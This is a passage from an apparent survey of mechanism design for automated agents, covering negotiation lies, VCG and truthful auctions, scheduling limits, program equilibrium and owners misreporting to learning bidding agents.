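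Zlotkin and Rosenschein also considered tossing the coin first and having both agents work for the winner. Suppose each agent wants a different stack reversed and the other left alone. Reversing a stack costs one agent 8 if it works alone, but two agents working together only 2 each, and each goal is worth 10. Under this deal, each agent gains 3 on average, more than the 2 it would gain if it were the only agent at the table. But the loser has to work for a result it does not want, so the deal depends on enforcement even more than the postmen's coin toss did.

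In all these examples, a goal is either met or not. In *Consenting Agents*, Rosenschein and Zlotkin describe a broader class, worth-oriented domains, in which an agent gives every state a value. Their example is the tile world, a grid on which agents push tiles around obstacles and into holes. Each hole has a value to one or both agents. An agent prefers to have all its holes filled, but it also benefits if only some are. *Compromise in negotiation* develops this approach, which lets agents settle for part of what they want instead of gambling on all of it.

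### Getting the other agent to do the hidden work

Side effects also create new opportunities to lie. Suppose agent 1 wants the black block on a gray one in slot 2, and agent 2 wants the white block on a gray one in slot 1. Acting alone, each would incur a cost of 8. A joint plan achieves both goals, with one role costing 6 and the other 2. If the agents are honest, each has an expected cost of 4 and saves 4.

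Agent 1 now says that any block will do as a base for the black one. It could apparently achieve this alone at a cost of 2, so it can refuse any deal that would cost it more. Agent 2 therefore has to accept the harder role, and agent 1 saves 6 while agent 2 saves 2. Despite the lie, agent 1 still gets the arrangement it wanted, because that is the only one that satisfies both agent 2's goal and agent 1's false one.

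A postman who hid a letter still had to deliver it himself, so hiding work often didn't benefit him. In the blocks world, however, the other agent may do the hidden work without knowing it. Zlotkin and Rosenschein found that this lie benefits the liar under every type of deal they considered, including those that use weighted coins.

Lies can pay even if the agents have no goal in common. Suppose each again wants a different stack reversed, but the goals are now worth only 8, the cost of achieving them alone. If the agents toss a fair coin and both work for the winner, each gains 2 on average. Agent 1 could claim that it would also accept another arrangement, which it could reach alone for 6. This makes its goal look less valuable, so it seems to need better odds to justify its share of the work. The product rule raises its chance of winning from 1/2 to 13/24, and its true expected gain rises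 to 2.33. (Zlotkin and Rosenschein give a chance of 4/7, which equalizes the declared gains but does not maximize their product.)

Zlotkin and Rosenschein could not find a mechanism that makes agents reveal their goals truthfully in these domains, though they did not prove that none exists. A VCG mechanism would make honesty a dominant strategy, but it requires payments, and they assumed that the agents had no money.

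### Pretending not to care

Agents may know each other's goals without knowing how much those goals are worth to each other. When two vehicles meet at opposite ends of a narrow bridge, each can see that the other wants to cross, but not how long it would be willing to wait. Since the agent that cares more does more of the work, both have reason to understate how much they care. If both go too far, they may miss a deal that would have helped them both.

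Zlotkin and Rosenschein compared two mechanisms, one strict and one tolerant, in which agents first declare what their goals are worth. If both agents declare at least as much as they would spend achieving their goals alone, the product rule applies. If only one does, that agent may make a take-it-or-leave-it offer or just pursue its own goal. If neither does, the strict mechanism ends the negotiation, while the tolerant one lets it continue.

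Suppose working alone would cost each agent 8, and a joint plan has roles costing 6 and 2, as before. If each goal is really worth 12, both agents can safely declare a value of 8 under either mechanism. Declaring less would let the other agent decide. The agents still reach a deal even though their declarations are false.

If each goal is worth only 6, neither agent would act alone, although together they could achieve both goals at an average cost of 4 each. Under the strict mechanism, honest declarations end the negotiation, and each agent misses out on a gain of 2. Under the tolerant mechanism, honest agents reach the deal, but either could declare a worth of 2 instead of 6, take the easy role and keep the whole gain of 4. If both did this, they would have no deal. Zlotkin and Rosenschein concluded that the strict mechanism is stable but inefficient here, while the tolerant one is efficient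 but unstable. They added that an agent would rarely know enough about the other's worth to exploit the tolerant mechanism safely.

They judge the strict mechanism on the assumption that no agent would overstate what its goal is worth. But if both agents in the example claimed that their goals were worth 9, they would pass the test, share the work and gain 2 each. The strict rules may therefore give a programmer reason to build an agent that exaggerates the worth of its goal.

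## Limits set by computation

VCG payments make honesty a dominant strategy only if the mechanism finds the outcome with the largest total value. With hundreds of bidders and items, finding that outcome may take too long to be practical, and a mechanism that uses a fairly good outcome instead can give programmers a reason to lie again. Working out what to bid and running a mechanism without a central computer also take effort.

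### Sharing jobs among machines

Noam Nisan and Amir Ronen began the study of such problems in 1999 with *Algorithmic Mechanism Design*, which considers *n* machines with different owners and a list of jobs. Only the owner knows how long the machine would take to do each job, and the owner counts that time as a cost. The rule-maker wants to minimize the makespan, the time at which the last machine finishes.

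VCG payments minimize the total work rather than the makespan. Here, that means holding a separate second-price auction for each job. Suppose machine A needs 60 minutes for each of three jobs, and machines B and C need 61. A wins all three and finishes after 180 minutes, although the machines could have finished in 61 minutes by taking one job each. With *n* machines, the makespan is never more than *n* times the best possible, because it can't exceed the minimum total work, and under any schedule at least one machine has to do at least 1/*n* of that minimum.

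Nisan and Ronen also proved that no deterministic truthful mechanism can guarantee a makespan of less than twice the best. Under a truthful mechanism, the payment a machine is offered for a set of jobs depends only on the other machines' reports, and the machine gets the set that leaves it the largest profit. Suppose two machines need an hour for each of four jobs, and the mechanism gives them two each. Machine 1 then becomes almost instantaneous at its own two jobs and very slightly slower at the other two. The payments it is offered stay the same, and its own set becomes more profitable compared with the others, so it keeps the same two jobs. Machine 2 still works for two hours, but if machine 1 took one of its jobs, all four would be finished in about an hour.

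Nisan and Ronen conjectured that the limit was *n*, which would mean that no deterministic truthful mechanism improves on the simple auctions. Over two decades, other researchers raised the proven limit from 2 to 2.41, 2.61, 2.75 and 3, and then to a figure that grows with the square root of *n*. Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Kovács showed that it is *n* in *A proof of the Nisan-Ronen conjecture* (2023). They consider jobs that only two machines can do in a reasonable time, a central machine and one of the *n* − 1 others. For any truthful mechanism, they find a case where the central machine gets all *n* − 1 jobs and needs about *n* − 1 hours, although each of the others could have done one job in an hour. Adding an hour-long job that only the central machine can do brings the ratio to *n*.

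The theorem places no restriction on computing time. The loss comes from truthfulness alone, and a faster computer would not reduce it.

Randomizing helps somewhat. *Tight Analysis of Randomized Truthful Scheduling* (Wang, Xu and Zhang, 2026) proves that a randomized mechanism that makes honesty the best choice on average cannot guarantee a ratio below (*n* + 1)/2. An older mechanism achieves (*n* + 5)/2. For ten machines, randomizing therefore lowers the best guarantee from 10 to between 5.5 and 7.5. Limiting the private information helps much more. If everyone knows the size of each job and only the machines' speeds are private, a truthful mechanism can find the best schedule.

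The rule-maker can also do better by paying after the work is done. In one of Nisan and Ronen's mechanisms, each machine is paid for the time it actually worked, minus the makespan, which the mechanism calculates from that machine's actual times and the others' declared times. The compensation cancels the machine's costs, so its utility is the negative of the makespan, and its owner, like the rule-maker, wants the makespan to be as short as possible. Honest reports then lead to the best schedule, but finding that schedule is NP-hard.

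### When the best allocation is out of reach

The same difficulty arises in combinatorial auctions, where agents bid for bundles because some items are worth more together than separately. Finding the most valuable set of compatible bids is NP-hard even if each agent wants only one bundle. A much faster greedy method sorts the bids by price per item and accepts each bid that does not conflict with one already accepted. *Truth Revelation in Approximately Efficient Combinatorial Auctions*, by Lehmann, O'Callaghan and Shoham, gives an example with two items, *a* and *b*.

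| Bidder | Wants | Bid | Bid per item | Greedy result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | *a* | $10 | $10.00 | wins |
| Green | *a* and *b* | $19 | $9.50 | loses |
| Blue | *b* | $8 | $8.00 | wins |

The greedy method produces a total value of $18, but the best outcome is worth $19. Suppose the auctioneer combines this method with the VCG payment formula. Without Red, Green would win, and the other bidders would get $19 of value. With Red, they get only Blue's $8. Red therefore owes $11 for an item it values at $10. If Red bids $9 instead, Green wins and Red owes nothing.

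Red's lie also raises the total value from $18 to $19. VCG payments tie each agent's utility to the total value, so when an algorithm misses the best outcome, an agent can gain from a false report that leads the algorithm to a better one, as Nisan and Ronen (2011) explain in *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms*. If several agents try this at once, they can lower the total value instead. In Nisan and Ronen's example, a faulty algorithm sells an item to the second-highest bidder at the third-highest bid. Alice values the item at $2 million, Bob at $1.7 million and Carol at $1 million. If all are honest, Bob wins, so Alice has reason to bid less than Bob. Bob then has reason to bid less than Alice, and Carol may end up with the item.

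Nisan and Ronen proved that almost every shortcut has this problem. With VCG payments, a shortcut is truthful essentially only if it finds the exact best outcome within some restricted set. For example, an auctioneer could sell all the items as one lot to the agent that values the lot most. This is fast and truthful, but if Green did not take part, Red would get both items, although only Blue wants *b*. Nisan and Ronen showed that any truthful shortcut with VCG payments will sometimes withhold an item from the only agent that wants it.

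They suggested letting each agent submit an appeal with its bid, giving alternative inputs for the algorithm to try. The mechanism keeps the result with the largest total, measured by the original bids. Red could bid its true value of $10 and ask for another run in which its bid counts as $9. An agent that thinks of a profitable lie can test it through the appeal, so it need not lie in its bid. This is weaker than dominance, because there may be a better lie that the programmer has not thought of.

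### Charging the lowest winning bid

Lehmann and colleagues kept the greedy method and replaced the payments. A winner pays its critical value, the lowest bid that would still have won. Red wins as long as it bids more than Green's $9.50 per item, so it pays $9.50. Blue pays nothing, because Red's success rules out Green and Blue would then have won with any bid.

This makes honesty a dominant strategy because the greedy method is monotone, meaning that a winning bid still wins if the bidder offers more money or asks for fewer items. Each bundle therefore has a threshold price that depends only on the other bids, as in a second-price auction. Asking for extra items cannot lower the threshold.

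The greedy method gives a better guarantee if it ranks each bid by its price divided by the square root of the number of items it covers. With *k* items for sale, the total value is then at least 1/√*k* of the best possible, or a tenth for 100 items. Lehmann and colleagues showed that no fast method can guarantee much more, assuming a standard conjecture about NP-hard problems. In the example, Green now scores 19/√2, or about 13.4, which puts it first and leads to the best outcome.

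The proof covers only single-minded bidders, who each want one particular bundle. Suppose Red bids $12 for *a*, and Green values either item alone at $10 and the pair at $30. Under the original ranking, if Green bids honestly, it wins both items, pays $12 for each and gains $6. If it lowers its bid for the pair to $23, Red wins *a* and Green gets *b* for free, gaining $10. Lehmann and colleagues proved that no payment rule can make the greedy method truthful for bidders like Green.

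How much this matters depends on who is bidding. In a New Zealand auction of timber rights, according to a report they cite, most bidders were close to single-minded because they wanted all the sites in one area. Rothkopf (2007) criticized the whole approach more harshly in *Thirteen Reasons Why the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Process Is Not Practical*, where he argued that research that keeps truthfulness but compromises on the other practical problems has limited practical value.

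### Paying to find out one's own value

A bidding program may have to plan a delivery route or test a product to determine its bid. Tuomas Sandholm pointed out in 1996 that if this work uses resources, a programmer has reason to model rivals even in a second-price auction.

Suppose an agent is bidding for a data set that is equally likely to be worth $100 or nothing to the agent's owner. The agent can test the data for $10. If it skips the test, its best bid is the average value, $50. If it runs the test, it bids $100 or nothing, depending on the result.

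| Rival's bid | Average gain without the test | Average gain with the test |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | $40 | $35 |
| $40 | $10 | $20 |
| $90 | $0 | −$5 |

The test is worth its cost only if the rival bids between $20 and $80. If the rival bids less, the agent should buy the data without testing it, and if the rival bids more, the data will probably be too expensive. An honest bid is still the agent's best bid given what it knows, but how much it should find out depends on the rival's bid.

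In *Costly Valuation Computation in Auctions*, Larson and Sandholm treat the choice of what to compute as part of an agent's strategy. They found that an agent may spend money working out a rival's value before its own, even in an ascending auction, where agents normally learn about each other for free by watching the bids.

Simple figures illustrate their argument. The rival's value is $100 with probability 80% and $30 otherwise, and the rival knows which. The agent's own value is $50 or $10 with equal probability. It costs the agent $2 to find out its own value but only $1 to find out the rival's. The agent learns nothing from bids below $30, because the rival would make them in either case. The agent can profit only if its own value is $50 and the rival drops out at $30.

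- If the agent works out its own value first, it gains 0.2 × 0.5 × $20 − $2, or nothing on average.
- If it bids up to $30 without any research, it sometimes pays $30 for an item worth $30 on average, and again gains nothing.
- If it studies the rival first, and looks at its own value only when the rival's is low, it gains 0.2 × ($10 − $2) − $1, or 60 cents.

The agent should therefore study the rival and, 80% of the time, give up without learning what the item is worth to the agent's owner. This assumes the agent has the data and methods to reproduce the rival's calculation, which is plausible for two delivery companies that use similar route planners but less so for firms with secret plans. Larson and Sandholm report that if computing is instead free but must stop at a deadline, agents bidding for a single item have no reason to study rivals in second-price or ascending auctions.

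Larson and Sandholm showed that when each agent selfishly decides what to compute, the outcome can be arbitrarily worse than if their computing were coordinated. Their related paper, *Strategic Deliberation and Truthful Revelation*, proves that changing the auction rules cannot fully solve the problem. If a mechanism only collects agents' values and does not help compute them, its outcome cannot depend on their reports without leaving some reason to misreport or to study one another.

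A seller can avoid the guessing by offering the item at a fixed price to one agent at a time. At a price of $40, the agent in the first example should test the data, regardless of who else is interested. But the item may go to an agent that values it less than a later one would have. The seller can instead accept rough bids and ask for more precision only when needed. According to *A Study of Limited-Precision, Incremental Elicitation*, mechanisms of this kind that satisfy certain natural constraints and have dominant strategies must closely resemble an ascending auction.

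### Leaving the hard work to the agents

The truthful mechanism in the proof of the revelation principle carries out every agent's strategy, so it also does the agents' calculations. Conitzer and Sandholm (2004), in *Computational criticisms of the revelation principle*, argued that the drawbacks of this arrangement can outweigh its benefits when computing and communication take resources.

Conitzer and Sandholm's first criticism was of the requirement that agents report their whole type at once. Suppose one agent knows which of a thousand sites a project will use, and another knows the cost of building on each. In a direct mechanism, the second agent must work out and report all thousand costs. A mechanism that first gets the site from the first agent needs only one cost from the second. Conitzer and Sandholm showed that asking in steps can reduce an exponential amount of communication and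 computing to a linear amount.

Conitzer and Sandholm also criticized the requirement that mechanisms be truthful. Suppose the rule-maker wants outcome X, but an agent prefers Y and some lie would always bring Y about. A truthful mechanism has to choose Y, while an untruthful one can choose X when the reports are honest and leave the agent to look for the lie. If the agent finds it, the outcome is Y, the same as under the truthful mechanism. If the search is too hard, the agent reports honestly and the rule-maker gets X. Conitzer and Sandholm constructed settings where the truthful mechanism requires the rule-maker to solve an NP-hard problem, while the untruthful one passes that problem to an agent and does strictly better if the agent fails to solve it.

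Computational hardness is a risky basis for real rules. As Nisan and Ronen noted about similar proposals, NP-hardness means that some cases are hard, but a profitable lie may be easy to find in typical ones. A lie that is too hard for one program to find may also be easy for its successor. The rule-maker in these constructions is safe because even a successful lie leads to an outcome the rule-maker had already accepted. If a lie could lead to a worse outcome, the rule-maker would be relying on the agents' programs being too weak to find it.

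### When the agents run the mechanism

Zlotkin and Rosenschein wanted protocols without a central decision-maker, but VCG payments require someone to collect the reports, choose the outcome and calculate what each agent owes. If the agents do this work, they have new ways to cheat. In 2004, Jeffrey Shneidman and David Parkes divided an agent's actions in such a system into reporting its own type, passing on other agents' messages and carrying out its share of the computation. They called a specification faithful if no agent has reason to depart from it in any of these activities.

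Their case study was interdomain routing. The internet consists of separately owned networks that carry one another's traffic. In 2002, Joan Feigenbaum and colleagues had proposed a mechanism that sends traffic along the cheapest path and pays the networks along it according to the VCG formula. The networks pass on the cost reports and calculate the prices themselves, much as they already calculate routes.

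Suppose network S sends traffic to network T. Carrying a batch of packets through network K costs 2 cents. The only alternative runs through L, which costs 2 cents, and M, which costs 3. K receives 5 cents, the cost of the alternative, and cannot gain by misreporting its own cost. But K could change M's reported cost to 7 cents while passing the report on. The alternative would then appear to cost 9 cents, and K would receive 9. S could also cheat by entering 2 cents instead of 5 when it calculates its own bill.

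Duplication removes the reward for both tricks. M's report also reaches S through L, so S would notice that the two copies disagree. A second copy can always arrive, because K's payment is defined only if some route avoids K. S's neighbors K and L check the bill by repeating S's calculation from copies of the messages it used. A trusted bank then compares the results. If they differ, the networks have to repeat that stage, and no traffic flows until the results match. A false entry by S therefore causes a delay and saves S nothing, and K cannot use its role as a checker to raise its own price. Once traffic is flowing, the bank fines any network that underpays, and the fine is larger than the amount the network saved.

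An agent might gain from one deviation only by combining it with another, such as a false cost report backed up by an altered message. Shneidman and Parkes therefore required that an agent never gain from tampering with messages or calculations, whatever else it does. If the mechanism would also be truthful with an honest center, the whole specification is faithful.

The result is an equilibrium, not dominant strategies. Following the specification is best for K whatever the other networks' costs are, provided they follow it too. If S could bribe all its neighbors to submit the same false bill, the bank would not detect the fraud. Every neighbor also has to repeat the work, which adds to the cost of running the network.

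Some calculations do not need to be duplicated. Under VCG payments, every agent does best under the outcome with the largest total value, so all of them can help to find it. An agent should not calculate how well the others would have done without it, because that figure determines its own payment. In the decision about moving network maintenance to the afternoon, A owed $25. B and C could calculate that amount, since the money leaves the group and neither would gain by changing it.

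### Rules found by computer

In 2002, Conitzer and Sandholm proposed automated mechanism design, in which a program searches for the best mechanism for one particular situation. The rule-maker lists the possible types, their probabilities and the possible outcomes. The program must then find the probability of each outcome and the payments for every combination of reports. Truthfulness and voluntary participation become linear inequalities in these probabilities and payments, so if the rule-maker allows random outcomes, standard linear programming software can find the best mechanism.

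The earlier example, where the seller values the item at $0 or $90 and the buyer at $10 or $100, is small enough to solve by hand. The best mechanism without a subsidy is as follows.

| Seller's value | Buyer's value | Chance of a trade | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $100 | 100% | $50 |
| $0 | $10 | 62.5% | $10 |
| $90 | $100 | 62.5% | $90 |
| $90 | $10 | 0% | – |

A buyer with a value of $100 gains $28.13 on average, whether they report that value honestly or claim a value of $10. If the chance of the small trades were any higher, the buyer would gain more by lying. This mechanism achieves an average gain from trade of $28.13 out of a possible $30. A fixed price of $10 achieves $27.50, the most any unsubsidized mechanism can achieve here without randomizing.

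The problem grows quickly with the number of agents. Two agents with ten types each can send 100 combinations of reports, and ten such agents can send ten billion. The quality of the answer also depends on how accurate the listed types and probabilities are. If the $100 buyer thought the seller was more likely to value the item at $0, the buyer would then gain by claiming to value it at $10.

Later researchers avoided listing every combination by training neural networks. RegretNet, which Paul Dütting, Parkes and colleagues introduced in 2019, takes bids for several items and returns an allocation and payments. Its training rewards revenue and penalizes the amount that bidders could gain by misreporting. This amount, called "regret", usually ends up small but not zero, so the auction is only approximately truthful. The estimate of regret depends on how thoroughly the training searches for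 profitable lies.

All these methods need preferences in numerical form, which an agent negotiating over an open-ended task may not have. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) proposes writing the rules as text and revising them with a language model. The rule-maker publishes a draft, and agents respond to it and look for loopholes. The model then identifies which part of the text allowed each exploit and suggests a revision, and the cycle repeats. The aim is rules that are approximately truthful and that agents would accept voluntarily.

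Zhang and colleagues simulated other parts of their system but did not measure how much the revisions reduce the gains from cheating. They plan to do that in later work. Even good results would be weaker evidence than a proof of truthfulness, because they would cover only the exploits that the test agents had found.

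## Programming a learning agent as a move in a game

Before any agent acts, every owner chooses either a program for their agent or what to tell a program that somebody else wrote. This choice is a move in a game among the owners. Rules that make honesty an agent's best action don't always make it the best choice for the owner.

### Programs that read each other

In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) asked what happens if the rules let programs read one another's code before acting. He took the idea from John von Neumann, who explained in the 1940s that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read.

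In the internet game described earlier, the defective software is dominant, and both users end up with a delay of 3 ms. Suppose that each user instead submits a program to a computer that runs both, and that each program can compare the two texts before choosing a version of the software. Both users submit the following program:

- If the two texts are identical, run the correct version.
- Otherwise, run the defective version.

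The texts match, so both users wait 1 ms. If one user submits a different text, the other user's program runs the defective version, and the user who deviated waits at least 3 ms. The matching programs are therefore an equilibrium, although the users play only once and nobody fines them.

Tennenholtz proved a similar result for any game with a finite number of actions and any number of players. Programs can sustain any combination of strategies that gives each player at least the payoff that player could secure if all the others tried to minimize it. The shared program specifies each player's strategy and a punishment for any player whose program text differs.

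This allows many outcomes, including unfair ones. An internet user can always keep the delay to at most 3 ms by running the defective version, so any outcome with average delays below 3 ms for both users can be an equilibrium. For example, B might always run the correct version while A tosses a coin to choose between the two versions, which gives A an average delay of 0.5 ms and B one of 2.5 ms. Both users running the defective version also remains an equilibrium. The users still have to agree on a text, like the companies at the standards meeting.

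Exact matching is also fragile, since a stray space in one copy would make both programs defect. In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) proposed a program that cooperates outright with a small probability and otherwise simulates how the other program would respond to it, then copies that response. The small chance of cooperating without simulating keeps two such programs from simulating each other forever. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, which traces games between programs back to work by McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988, extends this approach to a much wider range of outcomes. It also proves that simulation cannot achieve every outcome that comparing texts can, unless the programs have access to the same random numbers.

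All these results hold only if the code a program reads is the code its rival runs. Tennenholtz's shared computer guarantees this, but companies that run agents on their own servers would need another way to prove it.

### Lying to one's own agent

Many agent owners neither write their agent's code nor see a rival's. An advertiser, for example, might enter the value of a click, and a learning program then bids in thousands of auctions. In *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) studied what owners should tell such programs.

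The agents minimize regret, so each agent's average result approaches that of the best fixed action in hindsight. One common method, multiplicative weights, gives every action a weight, raises the weights of actions that would have done well, and picks actions at random, favoring those with larger weights.

Each owner reports a parameter, such as a cost, to their own agent. The agents then play the same game many times, and each tries to maximize its utility, calculated from its owner's report. The owner's payoff is the average utility calculated with the true parameter. Kolumbus and Nisan call the resulting game among the owners a meta-game.

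In their main example, two firms make the same product at a true cost of 1/2 per unit. If they make *q*₁ and *q*₂ units, the price is 1 − *q*₁ − *q*₂. Each firm's agent chooses how much to make. If the firms report costs of *x*₁ and *x*₂, firm 1's agent ends up making, on average,

*q*₁ = (1 + *x*₂ − 2*x*₁)/3

and firm 2's output follows the same formula with the reports swapped. This is the only equilibrium of the game with the reported costs, and any pair of regret-minimizing agents approaches it.

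| Reported costs | Output of firm 1 | Output of firm 2 | Price | Profit of firm 1 | Profit of firm 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/36 | 1/36 |
| 3/8 and 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 5/8 | 1/32 | 1/64 |
| 2/5 and 2/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 3/5 | 1/50 | 1/50 |

If firm 2 is honest, firm 1 does best to report 3/8. Its agent then produces too much given the firm's true costs. If firm 2 still produced 1/6, firm 1's profit would fall to 1/48. But firm 2's agent responds to the lower price by cutting its output to 1/8, which more than makes up for the loss. Firm 1 gets the same profit as if it had publicly committed to producing 1/4 before firm 2 chose its output.

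Firm 2 has the same incentive, and in the owners' equilibrium both report 2/5. Each then earns 1/50, less than the 1/36 it would earn if both were honest. If one firm alone went back to reporting 1/2, it would earn only about 1/56. Customers benefit from the lower price.

The result can be different when the firms' costs are unequal. Suppose firm 1's true cost is 0.25 and firm 2's is 0.55. With honest reports, firm 1 makes 0.35 units, firm 2 makes 0.05, and firm 1 earns 0.1225. If firm 1 instead reports a cost of 0.10, its agent makes 0.45 units and the price falls to 0.55, which leaves firm 2 no profit on any sale. Firm 2's agent stops producing, and firm 1 earns 0.135.

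Kolumbus and Nisan proved that honest reports are an equilibrium in this type of market only if at least one firm would produce nothing anyway, or if both have zero costs and so cannot report lower ones.

### Why a dominant strategy does not protect honesty

An owner with a dominant strategy can have a reason to lie, even though an honest agent will learn to use that strategy whatever the other agent does. An example adapted from Kolumbus and Nisan shows why. Company A can keep its data open or closed, and company B can invest in a service that uses the data. Their payoffs, in dollars with A's first, are as follows.

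| | B invests | B does not invest |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps its data open | 3, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A keeps its data closed | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Keeping its data closed is A's dominant strategy, because it earns A $1 more whatever B does. If both owners are honest, A's agent learns to keep the data closed, B's agent learns not to invest, and each company gets $2 per round. If A instead tells its agent that open data is worth $5 more than it is, the agent keeps the data open, B's agent learns to invest, and A gets $3 per round.

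Dominance compares A's two actions while holding B's action fixed. Over many rounds, however, B's agent adapts to what A's agent usually does. A's agent cannot take advantage of this because it measures each action against the moves B's agent actually made and ignores how those moves might have changed. A's owner can foresee this adaptation and choose a report that brings it about.

Kolumbus and Nisan proved that this happens in every two-player game with finitely many actions where one player has a dominant strategy but would do better by publicly committing to a different one. The owner must also be able to misreport payoffs by a large enough amount. The internet game does not meet the commitment condition, because if user A committed to the correct software, B would still install the defective version and A would wait 4 ms instead of 3.

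A can gain even more by exaggerating only one payoff, the $1 for open data when B does not invest. If A reports a huge number for it, A's agent keeps the data open about half the time, B's agent nearly always invests, and A averages almost $3.50. B can respond by reporting nearly $4 instead of $3 for not investing when the data is open. A's agent then has to keep the data open almost all the time to get B's agent to invest. A ends up with about $3 and B with about $4, so both do better than if they had reported honestly.

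In games like matching pennies, where one player wants the two actions to match and the other wants them to differ, either owner can usually gain by lying alone. But when both have chosen their best lies, they get the same payoffs as if both had been honest.

### How learning agents reverse the auction results

Honest bidding is a dominant strategy in second-price auctions, while first-price auctions reward bidders for guessing what their rivals will bid. *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) shows that when learning agents bid for their owners, the owners have reason to misreport their valuations to the agents in second-price auctions and to report them honestly in first-price ones.

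Suppose two agents using multiplicative weights compete in a long series of second-price auctions. One owner reports a value of $1 and the other 50 cents. The first agent soon learns to bid more than 50 cents every time. The second agent then always loses. Because every bid it could make earns nothing, it stops learning before settling on its honest bid of 50 cents, and its bids stay spread between zero and 50 cents. In the simulations, the winner paid about 27 cents on average.

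This gives an owner whose true value is 40 cents a reason to lie. If the owner reports that value honestly, they would lose to the 50-cent rival almost every time. By reporting $1 instead, they win almost every auction at an average price of 27 cents, gaining about 13 cents each time.

In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid, so the agent with the higher value keeps trying to bid less. If its bids fall well below 50 cents, the other agent can win at a profit and learns to bid more. The price settles near 50 cents, which is what a second-price auction with honest bids would charge. An owner with a value of 40 cents who reported $1 would win each auction at a loss of about 10 cents. Since the owners get the same outcomes as in a second-price auction with honest bids, they have practically nothing to gain by lying.

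The proofs cover two bidders whose values never change and whose agents never bid above the reported value. The second-price theorem is for agents that use multiplicative weights, although simulations with another common algorithm gave similar results. The first-price theorem is for "mean-based" agents, which rarely choose an action that has done much worse than another so far, and it assumes that the agents' average behavior settles down. Low regret alone does not guarantee the first-price result. If both values are $1, two agents can cycle through identical bids of 0, 46, 64 and 73 cents. Each agent then earns an average of just over 27 cents per auction, and no fixed bid would have earned more. The seller gets less than 46 cents on average instead of about $1.

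Changing values can also restore honest bidding in second-price auctions. *Convergence Analysis of No-Regret Bidding Algorithms in Repeated Auctions* (2020) proves that mean-based agents learn to bid honestly if they draw new values for each auction and start with a period of random exploration. New values help because an agent that sometimes has the higher value and sometimes the lower keeps getting useful feedback.

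In *Randomized Truthful Auctions with Learning Agents*, Aggarwal, Perlroth and colleagues (2024) found that the problem extends beyond second-price auctions to other truthful auctions that do not use chance. It also depends on how fast the agents learn. With multiplicative weights in a second-price auction, the losing agent comes to bid honestly if and only if it learns strictly faster than the winner.

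Their remedy is to add a little randomness. For example, the auctioneer could occasionally pick one bidder, draw a price at random and sell to that bidder if the bid is at least that price. Bidding too low would then sometimes miss a profitable purchase, and bidding too high would sometimes lead to a loss, so even the weaker bidder's agent would learn to bid its owner's value. The seller loses some revenue on these random sales. Aggarwal and colleagues showed that over *T* auctions, a seller who must keep the same rules throughout can fall short of the ideal revenue by an amount that grows roughly with *T*³ᐟ⁴. Starting with the random rules and switching to a second-price auction at a preset time reduces the shortfall to roughly √*T*.

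Advertisers often give their agents a budget or a target cost instead of a value. *Incentive Compatibility in the Auto-bidding World* (2023) shows that an advertiser can gain by misreporting its budget in second-price auctions. *Strategic Budget Selection in a Competitive Autobidding World* (2023) shows that first-price auctions keep such reports honest if every agent multiplies all its values by a single factor to get its bids. That result uses a strict test, in which the worst equilibrium after an honest report must be at least as good for the advertiser as the best one after a lie. *Risk-Averse and Optimistic Advertiser Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding* (2025) instead compares the two worst equilibria with each other, or the two best. By either comparison, second-price auctions give advertisers no reason to misreport a target cost if their agents may bid a different multiple of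 value in each auction.

Better agents could also solve the problem without new auction rules. *Strategically-Robust Learning Algorithms for Bidding in First-Price Auctions* (2024) presents a bidding algorithm whose owner can gain at most on the order of √*T* by misreporting values over *T* auctions. The gain per auction therefore shrinks toward zero as *T* grows, however the competing bidders behave.

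### A seller who knows how the buyer learns

So far the rules have stayed fixed while the agents learned. A seller who can change the rules during a series of auctions may be able to exploit a buyer's learning agent. This is a practical danger because a 2015 study of Microsoft's Bing search engine found that most advertisers' bids were consistent with regret minimization.

*Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which a seller offers one item to the same buyer in each round. The buyer's value for the item is 25 cents half the time, 50 cents a quarter of the time and $1 a quarter of the time. A seller who sets one fixed price can earn at most 25 cents per round on average, or $300 over 1,200 rounds.

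Suppose the seller instead gives the item away for the first 600 rounds to anyone who bids $1, and charges $1 for it after that. The buyer's agent is mean-based and keeps a separate record for each value.

- When the value is 25 cents, bidding $1 gains 25 cents per round at first and then loses 75 cents per round. The early gains run out at round 800, and the agent stops buying.
- When the value is 50 cents, the agent gains 50 cents per round and then loses 50 cents per round. Its total stays above zero until the very end, so it keeps buying.
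- When the value is $1, the agent never loses money and always buys.

The seller earns $1 in every round from 601 to 800 and in half of the remaining 400 rounds, for a total of $400. With a more elaborate series of offers, the seller can take nearly all of the $600 that the item is worth to the buyer.

The agent still has low regret. When its value was 50 cents, it earned about zero in total, the same as if it had never bought. But it would have earned more by copying what it did when its value was 25 cents, which was to stop at round 800. Braverman and colleagues used this to design a better agent that also has low regret compared with how it behaved at its lower values. Against that agent, the seller can do no better in the long run than charge the best fixed price.

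Refusing to bid above the true value only partly protects a mean-based agent. The seller could require a bid of 50 cents for the first 400 rounds and then accept 25 cents as well. When the agent values the item at $1, it keeps bidding 50 cents to the end, because the 25-cent bid never overtakes the lead that the 50-cent bid built up in those first rounds. The seller earns $350.

Zhao (2026), in *From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions*, found a way to use any regret-minimizing algorithm to protect bidders. The agent learns what share of its possible values to assign to each bid, with higher values going to higher bids. If every bidder's agent learns this way, the seller's average revenue cannot stay above that of the best truthful auction, even if the seller changes the format every round. The result requires that, in every format, a higher bid never reduces the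 chance of winning and a bid of zero costs nothing.

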